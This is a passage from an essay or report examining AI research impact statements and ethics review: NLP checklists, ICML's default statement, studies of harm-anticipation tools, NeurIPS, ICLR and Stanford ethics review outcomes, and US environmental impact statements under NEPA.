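Two published forms show how little the ten-word cutoff distinguishes between answers. In *Responsible NLP Checklist*, the form attached to their paper on fact-checking at a later ACL conference, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga (2026) explained a "no" on risks with "We do not see any potential risks of our work". That answer is exactly ten words and would fail, but one more word would make it pass. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in their *Responsible NLP Checklist*, gave as their reason that the work was "solely for the public release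 of benchmark data". Their answer is long enough to pass, although releasing data can carry risks.

Blank explanations are better evidence than short ones, which may simply be concise. Among authors who answered "no" on risks, 17.1% gave no reason, the highest rate for any question on the form. The rate for the question about AI assistants was 3.1%. This might reflect difficulty as much as indifference, since explaining why a paper doesn't discuss its risks is harder than writing that a chatbot corrected the grammar. About 38 main-track papers passed review with a "no" on risks and no explanation, although the instructions asked for one.

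Jinnath and Zhao also looked for contradictions, such as an author who answers that the work involved no datasets, code or models and then claims to have documented them. Their abstract reports contradictions in 6% of forms, but the body of the paper reports them in 15.5% (281 of 1,809), and they do not explain the difference. The higher figure is better supported, because it matches a breakdown by section and none of their other counts produces 6%. A fair number of authors therefore filled in the form carelessly, but the section containing the risk question had no contradictions.

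All these authors may have expected few people to read their answers. On June 11, 2025, ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* that it would publish the forms of accepted papers. Jinnath and Zhao believe that authors knew this when they submitted, but anyone who filled in the form before the announcement may not have. ACL Rolling Review is applying the same rule to its later conferences, so researchers could check whether authors answer more carefully when they know the form will be public.

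### ICML's ready-made statement

ICML still requires a separate impact statement outside the page limit, much as NeurIPS did in 2020, but its 2026 call for papers offers two sentences that authors can use "verbatim". The first describes the paper as "work whose goal is to advance the field of machine learning". The second refers to "many potential societal consequences of our work" and continues, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". The 2025 wording was nearly identical.

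The ICML text is literally boilerplate. Authors who use it acknowledge that their work has many consequences without naming any. This is safer for them than using the sentence NeurIPS offered in 2020, which denied any foreseeable consequence and could therefore turn out to be wrong.

ICML intends the text for work whose consequences are "well established when advancing the field of machine learning". Hecht and colleagues had proposed the opposite, that authors address at least the harms the press had already covered. Because ICML also exempts speculative uses of general-purpose methods, authors mainly have to discuss harms that are specific to their paper and reasonably foreseeable.

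There is a case for letting authors use ICML's two-sentence default statement. Authors are best placed to anticipate harms specific to their own work, and readers gain little from another paragraph on the familiar dangers of fake video. If authors with nothing particular to add all used the default text, the other statements would be easier to find. But authors with a specific risk to report can use it too, and ICML gives them only a mild reason not to. It warns that the default text "will be apparent" if a reviewer later flags the paper for ethics review. In 2025, ICML also decided not to reject papers for omitting the compulsory statement, though reviewers could take its absence into account.

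Nobody appears to have published a count of the papers that use the default text. The share is probably above the 10% who opted out at NeurIPS in 2020, because ICML offers its default text to a much wider group than theorists, but that is a guess. ICML accepted 3,330 papers in 2025, according to *Whose Safety?* (2026), and a simple text search for both wordings would find most of the cases. It would be harder to read a sample of those papers and judge how many had a specific risk to report. For 2026, ICML is also publishing each accepted paper's original submission and reviews with the final version, so researchers could see how often anyone replaced the default text after a reviewer objected.

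## Can researchers foresee harm when they try, and what helps them?

An author who writes "not applicable" may be unable to think of a harm, or may have no reason to look for one. Published statements can't show which is true, but interviews and experiments can, at least in part. They suggest that most researchers can foresee more harm than they normally do.

### What researchers do when nobody asks

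*That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 20 computer scientists at ten North American universities about the unintended consequences of their research. Half were professors and half doctoral students or postdocs. All did applied work, and about half had released something to the public.

All 20 participants said researchers should consider the consequences of their work, but none did so proactively. Ten said they didn't spend enough time on it, and four said they spent none. They thought about consequences mainly when a form required it, such as a grant application or a conference ethics statement. This is modest evidence for requirements. However, one participant pointed out that people then think about harm while writing the paper, not while designing the study. Stanford's review of grant proposals tries to avoid this problem by asking earlier.

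Inexperience doesn't fully explain the neglect, since 18 of the 20 researchers had seen their own work have unintended consequences, good or bad. One had released a demo expecting little attention, but the public fed it more than a million inputs designed to make it fail. Another changed research topics after reading Reddit comments on a video of the project. Thirteen described how such an experience had affected their later decisions, but most of them were reacting to something that had already happened. In the clearest case of foresight, which involved no form, a doctoral student's supervisor turned down an idea because it could have harmful uses.

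Some of the obstacles they named limited their ability to anticipate harm, such as having no method to follow, little experience and too few collaborators from different backgrounds. None of them had used existing brainstorming aids, such as card decks for designers. Other obstacles reduced their motivation, above all the pressure to publish quickly.

Some researchers relied on ethics boards for human-subjects research to anticipate harm, although US rules bar those boards from considering effects on society at large. Others thought their good intentions made harm unlikely. One had worked on a computer vision project that made it easier for the National Security Agency to spy on people. This researcher had not anticipated that use but could probably have foreseen it, adding that "that is kind of why they were funding us".

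The sample is small. The invitation also mentioned the topic, so the people who accepted were probably more interested in it than their colleagues. If so, foresight is even rarer than the interviews suggest.

### Failures of imagination

In *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) put more weight on researchers' ability to foresee harm. They took the phrase "failure of imagination" from the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who used it for people who accept a new technology but picture its effects too simply. He contrasted this with a "failure of nerve", in which people refuse to believe the technology is possible. Boyarskaya and her co-authors thought failures of imagination were now the greater danger in AI, and looked for signs of them in 35 early versions of papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2020.

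Some of the statements fit this diagnosis well. The researchers who wrote them treated harm as war, national security threats or mass disaster, or as anything that slowed the technology's adoption. People who think this way will miss those who never use a system but are still affected by it, such as lecturers whose students rate them online or musicians whose songs are ranked by a streaming service.

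Other statements look more like advocacy. One group wrote that the benefits of its foundational research far outweighed any downstream risks. Another acknowledged that its method might fail in extreme circumstances, but asserted that this would have no "negative ethical or societal consequences". Nobody could know that, and researchers can admit as much without being able to predict specific harms.

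A few of the 35 did much better under the same deadline. One warned that its method could hurt people who earn money by labelling data on crowdsourcing sites, identifying both who could be harmed and how. Boyarskaya and colleagues don't report how common each kind of statement was, and they didn't interview the authors. They describe the link to failures of imagination as a conjecture, and their examples could equally be explained by authors not trying very hard.

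### Tools that suggest harms

Several groups have built software tools to help people think of a wider range of harms. *BLIP* (Pang, Santy and colleagues, 2024) tested one that draws on past events, a searchable catalogue of harms that a language model had extracted from technology magazines. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) described one that generates possible harms for each group of people that a planned use of AI might affect.

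*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) combines the two approaches. It runs inside the program where a developer writes instructions for a language model. It shows news reports of related incidents, then suggests uses, affected people and harms, which the developer can edit. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) gave a similar assistant to groups in workshops. In all these cases a person still judges the suggestions, unlike when a language model writes the whole statement.

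According to Wang and colleagues, the AHA! team evaluated its system through interviews with responsible AI researchers, which can't show whether people foresee more with it than without it. The other three groups made comparisons:

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Harms listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 9 computer scientists | Memory, then web search, then BLIP | 6.1 from memory, 3.9 more from searching, 7.0 more from BLIP (averages) |
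| Wang and colleagues | 42 people at one technology company | Farsight, a simpler version of it, or a written guide, assigned at random | Change when working unaided afterwards: up 2.4, up 3.0, down 0.1 (averages) |
| Govers and colleagues, chatbot companion | 6 workshops | With and without AI help | 96 with, 80 without (totals) |
| Govers and colleagues, kidney allocation | 4 workshops | With and without AI help | 46 with, 42 without (totals) |

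The Farsight experiment is the most informative because it tested what people could do after they stopped using the tool. Participants first spent up to ten minutes alone listing harms from an email summariser. They then used their assigned aid to list harms from a system that detects toxic text. Finally, they worked alone again, on an article summariser. Practice can't explain why Farsight users improved, since people who used the written guide had the same practice and didn't improve. Three of the people who used the guide listed fewer harms the second time they worked alone, possibly because the guide had tired them out.

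People also searched for harms differently after using Farsight. Before, most started from ways the model could fail, such as writing a wrong summary. Afterwards, more of them started from who would use the summariser and what for, then considered people affected indirectly. Researchers could take this habit to other projects, although Wang and colleagues tested for it only once, immediately after people had used Farsight.

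The BLIP result is harder to interpret because participants could copy harms from the catalogue. Adding seven more after running out of ideas twice is impressive, and it shows that computer scientists don't know many of the reported problems in their own area, but it doesn't show that they became better at anticipating new ones. The harms they added with BLIP were also more varied, covering 5.0 areas of life on average, such as health or politics, compared with 4.1 for those they listed from memory and 2.8 for those they added by searching.

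The first of these results may matter most for a conference. Without help, the nine participants listed six harms each in under eight minutes. They specialized in social media, voice assistants or virtual reality, and two worked on ethics-related topics, so theorists might do worse. Still, many authors who write a vague sentence about misuse could probably do better if they spent eight minutes on it.

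The workshops suggest that how much AI helps depends on what people already know. Govers and colleagues report that AI-assisted groups produced 48% more "impacts" for the chatbot companion, but this figure includes benefits and mitigations. The number of risks rose by only 20%, and by 10% for kidney allocation, where raters found the risks more specific to the application but no more plausible or severe. The researchers think that participants without medical expertise couldn't build on the suggestions. Their assistant used GPT-4.1, and current models would probably do better on medicine. With so few workshops, one unusually talkative group could also have changed the totals a lot.

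Worryingly, people who had discussed the chatbot with AI help were also less anxious about it and more comfortable recommending it to a friend (2.7 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.0), although their groups had listed more risks. Perhaps the longer list of mitigations reassured them. Prunkl and colleagues had feared that impact statements would falsely reassure readers, and writing the statements could also falsely reassure researchers.

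The evidence for ordinary forms, which are closest to what conferences use, is weaker. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study, teams completed one of three existing assessment forms for an imaginary video chatbot. The researchers concluded that such forms could help people imagine and mitigate harms, but they had no comparison group working without one.

### Were the longer lists more accurate?

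None of these experiments checked whether the listed harms later happened, so nobody knows whether the participants foresaw harm correctly. The researchers relied on ratings instead. In the Farsight study, seven raters judged 989 harms, with three rating each one. The average ratings for likelihood and severity did not change significantly, whichever aid participants had used.

If these ratings are right, a longer list contains more real warnings and more false alarms, in about the same proportion as a shorter one. A longer list is therefore useful to a developer who can check each item and discard the bad ones, but less useful to a reader who has to sort through the lists in thousands of papers.

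However, the raters agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. For example, one participant suggested that a wrong summary might damage a journalist's reputation, and the three raters scored the likelihood of this as 1, 3 and 4 on a scale of 1 to 4. With so much disagreement, the study could easily have missed a real change in quality, for better or worse.

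Govers and colleagues got more consistent ratings, and in their chatbot workshops, risks from the AI-assisted groups were rated somewhat more plausible (3.9 out of 5, versus 3.6) and more severe. But five people who find a risk plausible may all be wrong. The same limitation applies to studies of language models working alone. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies*, for example, reports that models trained on news coverage can generate descriptions of negative impacts that score well for coherence, structure, relevance and plausibility. A model could score well on all four by repeating what journalists have already written.

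No study followed participants long enough to see a change in their work, though there are some hints that it might change. After using Farsight, one person said they would reconsider whether the feature was worth developing. In a second BLIP study, six doctoral students looked for harms relevant to their own projects. One was building a model that adapts to each user's preferences and had not thought this could have bad consequences. After reading that too much personalisation might reduce creativity, the student said the team should perhaps think more about the feature. The researchers didn't report whether the team did.

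### People who don't want to look

Most of these participants had volunteered to spend an hour or more thinking about harm. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied people with less interest in responsible AI (RAI), observing about 22 hours of meetings at a technology organisation. The data scientists largely ignored the templates and training that a governance team had produced. One project team filled in its templates after the work was done, solely to show clients that it had complied.

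The researchers suspected that people had grown used to the standard examples, such as biased hiring software, and saw no connection to their own work. So they had a language model write more surprising stories about the kind of system each person was building. In one, software that schedules lift repairs keeps postponing maintenance on the accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, until the one disabled employee is trapped inside for hours.

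The researchers then compared these surprising stories with ordinary ones in a study of 29 practitioners, most of whom had no special commitment to responsible AI. Those who read the surprising stories spent ten times as long identifying harms and found five times as many new categories of harm. Both groups had examples, so a lack of examples doesn't explain the difference, and much of what looks like an inability to foresee harm may be boredom. But the researchers designed the stories to be severe as well as surprising, so people who learn from them may look for dramatic accidents and overlook duller, more common harms.

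Interest in a tool does not necessarily make people feel responsible for considering social impact. After the second study of BLIP, only three of the six students said they would use the tool for future projects. One student had learned "a lot" about social impact but wasn't sure that a person who builds technical systems should have to think about it.

### Can anyone foresee the harms of basic research?

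Some authors have a better excuse for not predicting harm. A theorist who proves that an algorithm converges faster has no particular application in mind. Thousands of people may use the result, and any harm will depend on choices they haven't made yet. A list of consequences would be guesswork, so an honest author should leave it out.

Boyarskaya and colleagues quote a general version of this argument by David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy. He wrote in 1982 that nobody can predict a technology's social consequences early in its life, when it is easy to change. By the time they are apparent, change has become "expensive, difficult, and time consuming". This is a serious objection to asking for complete forecasts. But the difficulty of making changes later is also a reason to ask about consequences early, since even an unreliable warning may be worth having while the technology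 is still easy to change.

A more modest requirement, that authors name only direct and plausible paths to harm, avoids much of the problem. ICML's 2026 rule is roughly this. The theorist with the faster algorithm can then write nothing, but a group that has built a better generator of human faces would have to mention fraud, because someone could use the generator for it as soon as it is released.

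It is hard to decide what counts as direct. Boyarskaya and colleagues mention general software for detecting sentiment, which developers built to assess product reviews and others later used to predict suicidal intent. The original developers could reasonably have called that use remote. Researchers also tend to see their own work as remote from harm. Nearly everyone Do and colleagues interviewed thought their own work was at too early a stage to cause harm worth worrying about, although all of them did applied research. None could say at what stage it would stop being too early.

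A conference could make the rule harder to evade by defining a direct path to harm as one that requires no further research. If a competent person could cause the harm with what the paper provides, the authors should discuss it. This definition would exempt most theory papers but very few released models. Its drawback is that it would miss some slow, indirect harms, though authors would have trouble predicting those anyway.

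### From a vague statement to a specific one

Suppose a group develops a method for generating photographs of people who don't exist. A typical first draft of its impact statement might read, "Our method could be misused to create fake images." This is true, but it would fit any paper on image generation.

Participants in the Farsight study had to fill in two columns for every harm, one for who would suffer and one for how. For the face generator, the entries might be "people on dating sites" and "a fraudster with a convincing profile persuades them to send money." This is better, but fraudsters can already do this with stolen photographs or older generators, so the researchers need to ask what their method changes.

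Say that older methods produce a single portrait of each invented person, while this one can show the same person at the beach, at work and with a dog. A suspicious victim can often expose stolen photographs by searching the web for the originals. Here there are no originals to find. The authors could then try an existing detector on their images, as the image-editing researchers did in 2020. With invented results, the finished statement might read:

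> Our method can generate many consistent photographs of one invented person. Romance fraudsters could use them to build profiles that an image search cannot expose. The detector we tested caught 60% of our images, compared with 95% of images from an earlier method. We are giving dating sites 10,000 examples to improve their detectors before we release the model.

This statement is less than half as long as the median NeurIPS statement in 2020. It leaves out the general decline of trust in photographs, which depends on far more than one paper. Its prediction could be wrong, since fraudsters may find stolen photographs good enough, but a reader can check it and a dating site can act on it.

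The hardest step is knowing how fraudsters work and how victims catch them. The researchers may never work that out by brainstorming among themselves, with or without software, but someone who moderates a dating site could probably explain it quickly.

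## Does ethics review change the research or only the paper?

Researchers who can't see a danger in their own project need an outsider to point it out. AI conferences have recruited ethics reviewers to do this since 2020, but only for finished work. Stanford University has tried reviewing projects earlier, just before researchers receive a grant. These two approaches provide some of the most direct evidence on whether a requirement can change the research itself.

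### What ethics reviewers ask for

*A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, or 3%. The organisers assigned two ethics reviewers to each. They accepted eight papers on condition that the authors made certain changes, and all eight eventually got in. They rejected one paper on ethical grounds because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes in time.

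Most of the advice in the ethics reviews was about the text of the paper. Liu and colleagues read the 96 public reviews, which covered 50 papers. Reviewers recommended adding something to the paper in 66.7% of the reviews and removing something in 6.3%. In 51%, they asked authors to identify or discuss a problem. In 27.1%, they asked for steps towards mitigating one, which sometimes meant only a longer discussion of possible safeguards. One reviewer told authors that they did not have to "fix" two concerns but should explain how these affected the value of their model.

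A few reviewers asked for changes to the research itself. One objected to a dataset of tiny images that its creators had withdrawn, and the authors promised to use a different one. Another recommended deleting experiments that predicted whether people were attractive. Authors can make changes like these at the end of a project, but by then it is too late to ask people for consent before collecting their data. The ethics chairs of NAACL said in 2021 that nothing in an "ethical considerations" section can remedy a failure to get that consent.

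Authors replied to 56 of the 96 public reviews, and they always accepted at least some of the suggestions when they replied. Bengio and colleagues counted 140 replies across all 452 ethics reviews. If the two counts are compatible, authors answered about a quarter of the reviews that stayed private, all of which concerned rejected papers. These authors had already seen their scores when the ethics reviews arrived, and many may have given up on the paper. For accepted papers, NeurIPS did not check whether authors had kept their promises unless it had made acceptance conditional.

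The flags were unreliable. In 97% of cases, only one of a paper's reviewers had flagged it. NeurIPS also had two separate committees review the same 882 papers that year to test consistency. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but they agreed on only three. When two ethics reviewers examined a flagged paper, both found no ethical issue about 35% of the time. Some of the original reviewers had apparently flagged papers simply because they thought the presentation was bad.

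### Following flagged papers to their next version

A harder test is what authors do after a conference rejects their flagged paper, because its reviewers can no longer reward or punish them. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues ran this test in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026), using ICLR, which publishes all submissions and their reviews, even for rejected papers.

The researchers collected 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026 and found that 2,498 had an ethics flag. Of those, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. Authors often change a paper's title or list of coauthors before resubmitting, so they searched a database of publications for similar titles, surnames and terms from the abstract. They kept the 601 best matches, read each pair of papers, and confirmed that 446 were later versions of the same project. For each one, they found the concern in the original review and compared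 the relevant parts of the two versions.

| What changed in the later version | Papers | Share of 446 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent or access to data | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods, such as data or experiments | 5 | 1% |

By this count, authors changed the research in 76 cases, or 17%. They removed information that identified people, obtained approval from an ethics board, added safety evaluations, or changed how they released their data.

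To find out why so few did, Nishi and colleagues read the complete review histories of 25 cases. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. The researchers also invited 25 authors to an interview, and three accepted. One had rewritten the introduction and abstract, left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared peer review to a "coin flip". Another called it "really about an editorial process", although that group had also recruited 5,000 participants for another round of annotation.

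Whether a paper gets an ethics flag depends largely on who reviews it. In the NeurIPS experiment, 20 of the 23 papers flagged in one set of reviews were not flagged in the other, so an author who ignores a concern and resubmits has a good chance of not hearing it again. Rejections on ethical grounds can be inconsistent too. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues interviewed 20 computer security researchers for *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, and one had seen a leading conference reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it. Nishi and colleagues want authors to disclose earlier flags when they resubmit.

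### Is 17% a low figure?

Whether the 17% is "concerning", as Nishi and colleagues call it, depends on how many flags deserved a response. If ICLR's flags were unfounded as often as those at NeurIPS in 2021, only about 290 of the 446 papers had a real problem, and the 76 changes would amount to 26% of those. Six of the 25 cases the researchers read closely involved practices that predated the flag, so the authors may have had little left to fix.

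Reviewers also sometimes want only a change of wording. If a reviewer asks for a discussion of surveillance and the authors add a good one, Nishi and colleagues would code the change as "mainly rhetorical", even though the authors did everything the reviewer asked. Two thirds of the NeurIPS ethics reviews recommended additions to the paper, so the 153 papers in this category probably include many that did what the reviewer asked and some that evaded it. The 217 papers with no relevant change are harder to defend, except where the flag was a mistake.

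Other problems suggest that 17% overstates the effect of flags. Researchers routinely add experiments and evaluations after a paper is rejected, whether or not anyone has mentioned ethics, and Nishi and colleagues did not code any unflagged papers for comparison. Some of the 76 groups would presumably have made the same changes without a flag.

The researchers did not confirm a later version for 1,411 rejected or withdrawn papers. If authors abandoned some of these projects because of a flag, the study misses the largest effect a flag could have. Many others may have later versions that the search missed, or may not have reappeared yet, since 1,100 of the 2,498 flags came from the 2026 conference.

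Papers flagged at ICLR also often did not get a full ethics review. In 2023, according to ICLR, the program chairs sorted through 190 flagged papers, and the ethics committee discussed at least 20 in detail. Papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10 got priority. Many authors whose flagged papers were rejected therefore probably received an ethics comment from one reviewer and none from a specialist, so their behaviour is not fair evidence that authors ignore expert advice.

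Finally, many flags don't concern future harm. Nishi and colleagues don't break down their results by type of concern, but NeurIPS (2023) did so for its own flags. Reviewers marked "inappropriate potential applications and impact" on 76 of the 395 flagged papers in the main track, about a fifth. They more often marked bias (122 papers), privacy and security (91) or inadequate evaluation (83). A change made in response to one of these flags may only fix an existing problem, such as names left in a dataset. We still don't know how often authors change their research after a warning about future misuse.

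Late review seems to have a limited effect on the research itself. Even if the flags caused all 76 changes, most authors with a valid concern to address did not change their methods or procedures, and the NeurIPS reviews suggest that specialists would often have accepted an added paragraph.

### Stanford's review before funding

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) started in 2020. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), who designed and ran the process, describe its first year, when it covered grants from the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). The institute could not release a grant until the applicants had completed the review.

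Applicants submitted a statement of at least a page with their proposal. The first part covered risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. The second part gave principles for reducing those risks and explained how the applicants had built them into the project's design. Bernstein and colleagues added the second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

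HAI first judged the proposals on merit and sent only those it wanted to fund to a faculty panel. The panel included philosophers, sociologists, historians and medical researchers as well as computer scientists, and at least two members read each proposal. They rated their concern from 1 to 5, met to discuss the most worrying projects, and decided which applicants had to respond in writing. According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, the exchange takes one to two weeks. The panel then gave HAI a recommendation, and HAI made the final decision.

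In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It sent back all six large proposals and 10 of the 35 smaller "seed" proposals (29%), three of them more than once. It eventually supported all 41. On 26 of the 35 seed proposals, panel members raised at least one ethical issue that the applicants had not mentioned. This is good evidence that an outside reader can foresee issues that researchers miss, though nobody checked whether the extra issues turned into real harms.

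One of the large projects was a system of AI tutors. The panel noticed that software rewarded for keeping students engaged might concentrate on the students who were easiest to engage and neglect poorer students, who drop out more often. It also asked whether schools would use the tutors to replace teachers. The researchers committed to designing the system for classrooms with a teacher present, testing whether it worked for diverse groups, and consulting experts on educational equity.

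A project on detecting stress at work went less well. The applicants recognised that employers or repressive governments could use the technology for surveillance, but promised only to take privacy seriously. When the panel asked for specific design features, they explained how they would protect their own data, which did not address what might happen after someone commercialised the product. They eventually agreed to explain in every paper from the project what privacy protections the design had and why these mattered. The panel accepted this, so even an early review led largely to a promise about what the papers would contain.

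### How many Stanford projects changed?

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 seed grants and received answers from 23 projects. Of the respondents, 58% said the process had influenced their project's design. Stanford gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%, so the true share could be well under half. The figure was 67% among researchers whose proposals the panel had sent back, but that group includes at most ten projects.

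Of the 16 researchers interviewed, only four could name a specific part of the research that they had changed. One reorganised an engineering project on well-being in buildings around how to protect privacy, after what the researcher called a "pretty strong reaction" from the panel. Another changed how the team worked with local experts. Six more said it was too early to name a change but expected the review to shape their projects. Five saw no effect on their design, and the last had already collected the data that the panel was worried about.

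The interviews are better evidence that researchers anticipated harm. Eight of the 16 researchers said the process raised issues that were new to them. Another researcher described spending two hours with colleagues thinking of "bad ways of using this technology", because they knew a panel would read the result and didn't want to embarrass themselves. Most NeurIPS authors surveyed in 2020 expected no such scrutiny.

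Stanford's 58% and ICLR's 17% aren't directly comparable because they measure different things. The Stanford researchers reported an influence, which could include a change of emphasis nobody else would notice, and they may have wanted to be polite about a panel of their colleagues. For ICLR, Nishi and colleagues counted only changes they could see in a paper and connect to a particular concern. Their method wouldn't work at Stanford, because a researcher who changes a plan in response to a panel never writes the paper the old plan would have produced.

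The four interviewees who named a specific change, 25% of the 16, are a fairer comparison. With so few people, the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 52%. If the six who expected changes all followed through, the share would rise to 63%. The projects also differed in risk, since every paper in the ICLR study had a flag, while the Stanford panel let most seed proposals through without asking for a reply. The figures show that early review can change something more basic than late review can, since no conference reviewer can alter the question a finished study set out to answer, but they can't establish that early review changes more projects.

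### Later evidence and other institutions

By late 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth $67 million in funding, from over 250 researchers, according to a letter in which Stanford HAI (2024) urged the US National Science Foundation (NSF) to adopt something similar. The staff code every proposal for its risks and proposed remedies. They report that bias came up in 80% of projects and deliberate misuse in 61%, but not how many projects changed.

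The letter does include one of the clearest examples of a requirement leading researchers to anticipate a harm. A group planned to build an algorithm that predicts whether new chemicals are toxic. While using the examples in the statement's instructions, the researchers realised that someone could use the same algorithm to design poisons. They promised to publicise its intended uses and monitor how people used it. The panel wanted stronger measures, so the researchers consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and asked the panel for help. The panel then began to develop a framework for handling misuse of AI in biomedicine. It is unclear from the letter whether the algorithm itself changed.

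The NSF already asks applicants about "broader impacts", but Prunkl and colleagues noted that funders mostly use the term to mean benefits. HAI suggested adding harms to the same section and recruiting extra reviewers to assess them.

Some companies also review projects early. The NeurIPS chairs write in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford had launched similar reviews for approving projects and had cited NeurIPS as an impetus. This would be an important indirect effect of the conference rules. But Bernstein and colleagues date Microsoft's research ethics program to 2013, seven years before the first NeurIPS requirement, so the chairs must have meant a later review or been mistaken. The chairs also give no figures on what any of these reviews changed.

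### Timing, money or self-selection?

Timing and money probably both matter, but neither seems to achieve much alone. The Stanford researcher who had already collected the data shows why timing matters. NAACL's organisers learned the same lesson in 2021, when they conditionally accepted seven papers. Their *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* concluded that ethics review should happen while researchers are designing a study, and that university ethics boards should do most of it. That would help with consent and data collection but do little about societal harm, which US boards are not supposed to consider.

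Researchers seldom seek early advice on their own. Two of the senior researchers Hantke and colleagues interviewed recalled a service that answered authors' questions about the ethics of their papers. It closed, partly because few people used it. Researchers whose work has the most serious ethical problems may also be the least likely to ask, since they often don't notice those problems.

Funders can make applicants respond to an ethics review by withholding money until they do. Conferences can apply similar pressure by withholding acceptance. At NeurIPS in 2021, authors answered fewer than a third of their ethics reviews, but all eight conditionally accepted papers were eventually accepted, as were six of the seven at NAACL. Late review can therefore get results when organisers insist, although many of NAACL's conditions were requests to clarify the text.

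Self-selection almost certainly makes the Stanford results look better than a typical funder could expect. A few participants told interviewers that they had applied partly because of the ethics review, and researchers who disliked the idea could look for money elsewhere. The review can't include people who never apply, so making it a condition of funding doesn't avoid self-selection, although HAI argues that it does because it includes every applicant. Still, the participants were not all enthusiasts, since 37% of survey respondents whose proposals had passed without a reply would go through the process again only if they had to.

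Stanford could settle much of this with records it already has. Researchers who answer the panel put their commitments in writing, and many of the early projects should have published results by now. Someone outside the program could compare the commitments with the results, as Nishi and colleagues compared reviews with papers. That could show, for example, whether researchers tested the AI tutors with diverse groups of students, as they had promised.

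## How do environmental impact statements get their force?

A US agency that writes a careless impact statement may have to defend it in court, whereas an author who writes one for a conference is accountable only to the conference. For most of the history of the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), the judge could also stop the agency's project. The act's text barely provides for these consequences. Congress required a statement, and judges decided what should happen to an agency that wrote a bad one. Congress then sharply reduced those consequences in a law that President Trump signed on December 3, 2026.

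### Why Congress wanted an "action-forcing" device

By the late 1960s, many Americans blamed the government for some of the country's environmental damage. *Environmental Impact Assessment* (Ortolano and Shepherd, 1995) explains that the agencies responsible for dams, highways and energy facilities seemed to want to build without limit, and that their mission statements did not require them to account for the harm.

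Lynton Caldwell, a political scientist who advised the Senate, told a hearing in 1969 that the new environmental policy needed an "action-forcing" part. A declaration that nature matters would not have changed much by itself, because an official whose job was to build highways could agree with it and still build them as before. Congress supplied the action-forcing part in a single clause, which requires "a detailed statement by the responsible official".

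Congress' *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (2025), as amended up to July 2025, requires the statement to cover the project's foreseeable effects, its unavoidable harms if it goes ahead, and the alternatives. The statement must also compare short-term uses of the environment with its long-term productivity, and list any federal resources that the project would commit irreversibly. The official must first consult the federal agencies with relevant expertise, such as a wildlife agency when a proposed dam could affect fish, and their comments become public along with the statement.

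### From proposal to decision

A railway in Utah shows how the procedure works. Seven counties wanted to build an 88-mile line out of the Uinta Basin, which produces crude oil. They needed permission from the Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that approves new railways.

NEPA covers "major Federal actions", which Congress defines as actions that an agency determines are under "substantial Federal control and responsibility". These include an agency's own projects and many private or local projects that need a federal permit or funding. Congress excluded projects with minimal federal funding, actions whose effects fall entirely outside the United States, and decisions in which the agency has no discretion. The railway was covered because the Board had the discretion to refuse it.

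The agency then decides how much review the action needs. Each agency keeps a list of "categorical exclusions", types of action that normally have no significant effect, such as routine repairs to a building. These need neither an assessment nor a statement. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported an official estimate that about 95% of NEPA reviews were exclusions and less than 1% were full statements. NeurIPS did not sort papers this way in 2020, and asked theorists and the builders of face generators for the same section.

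If no exclusion applies and the effects are probably minor or unknown, the agency writes a short public document, called an environmental assessment, to decide whether a full EIS is necessary. If it isn't, the agency issues a "finding of no significant impact" and the review ends. This finding resembles a theorist's "not applicable" in an AI impact statement, except that the agency has to publish its reasons and opponents can challenge them.

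For a project with obviously significant effects, like the railway, the agency goes straight to an EIS. It publishes a notice of intent and asks the public which effects, alternatives and studies it should consider. This stage, called scoping, is meant to focus the work on the issues that matter for that project.

In an EIS, the agency has to compare a reasonable range of feasible alternatives, including "no action". Conference statements have no equivalent. For the railway, the Board compared three routes with building nothing. Since 2023, an agency must also analyse any environmental harm that would result from not going ahead. The alternatives give the reader options to choose between, which a list of harms alone does not. An AI researcher under a similar rule would have to compare releasing a model to everyone, releasing it to selected users and not releasing it at all.

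The later stages come mainly from regulations that the White House's Council on Environmental Quality issued in 1978. These required an agency to publish a draft EIS, give the public at least 45 days to comment, and respond to the comments in the final version. The Board held six public meetings, collected more than 1,900 comments and produced a final statement of over 3,600 pages.

At least 30 days later, the agency could issue a record of decision. The record had to name the alternative that was best for the environment and explain whether the agency had adopted every practicable way of avoiding harm. The agency could still choose a different alternative. Finishing a NEPA review does not automatically grant or deny approval (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

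### How judges gave the statement force

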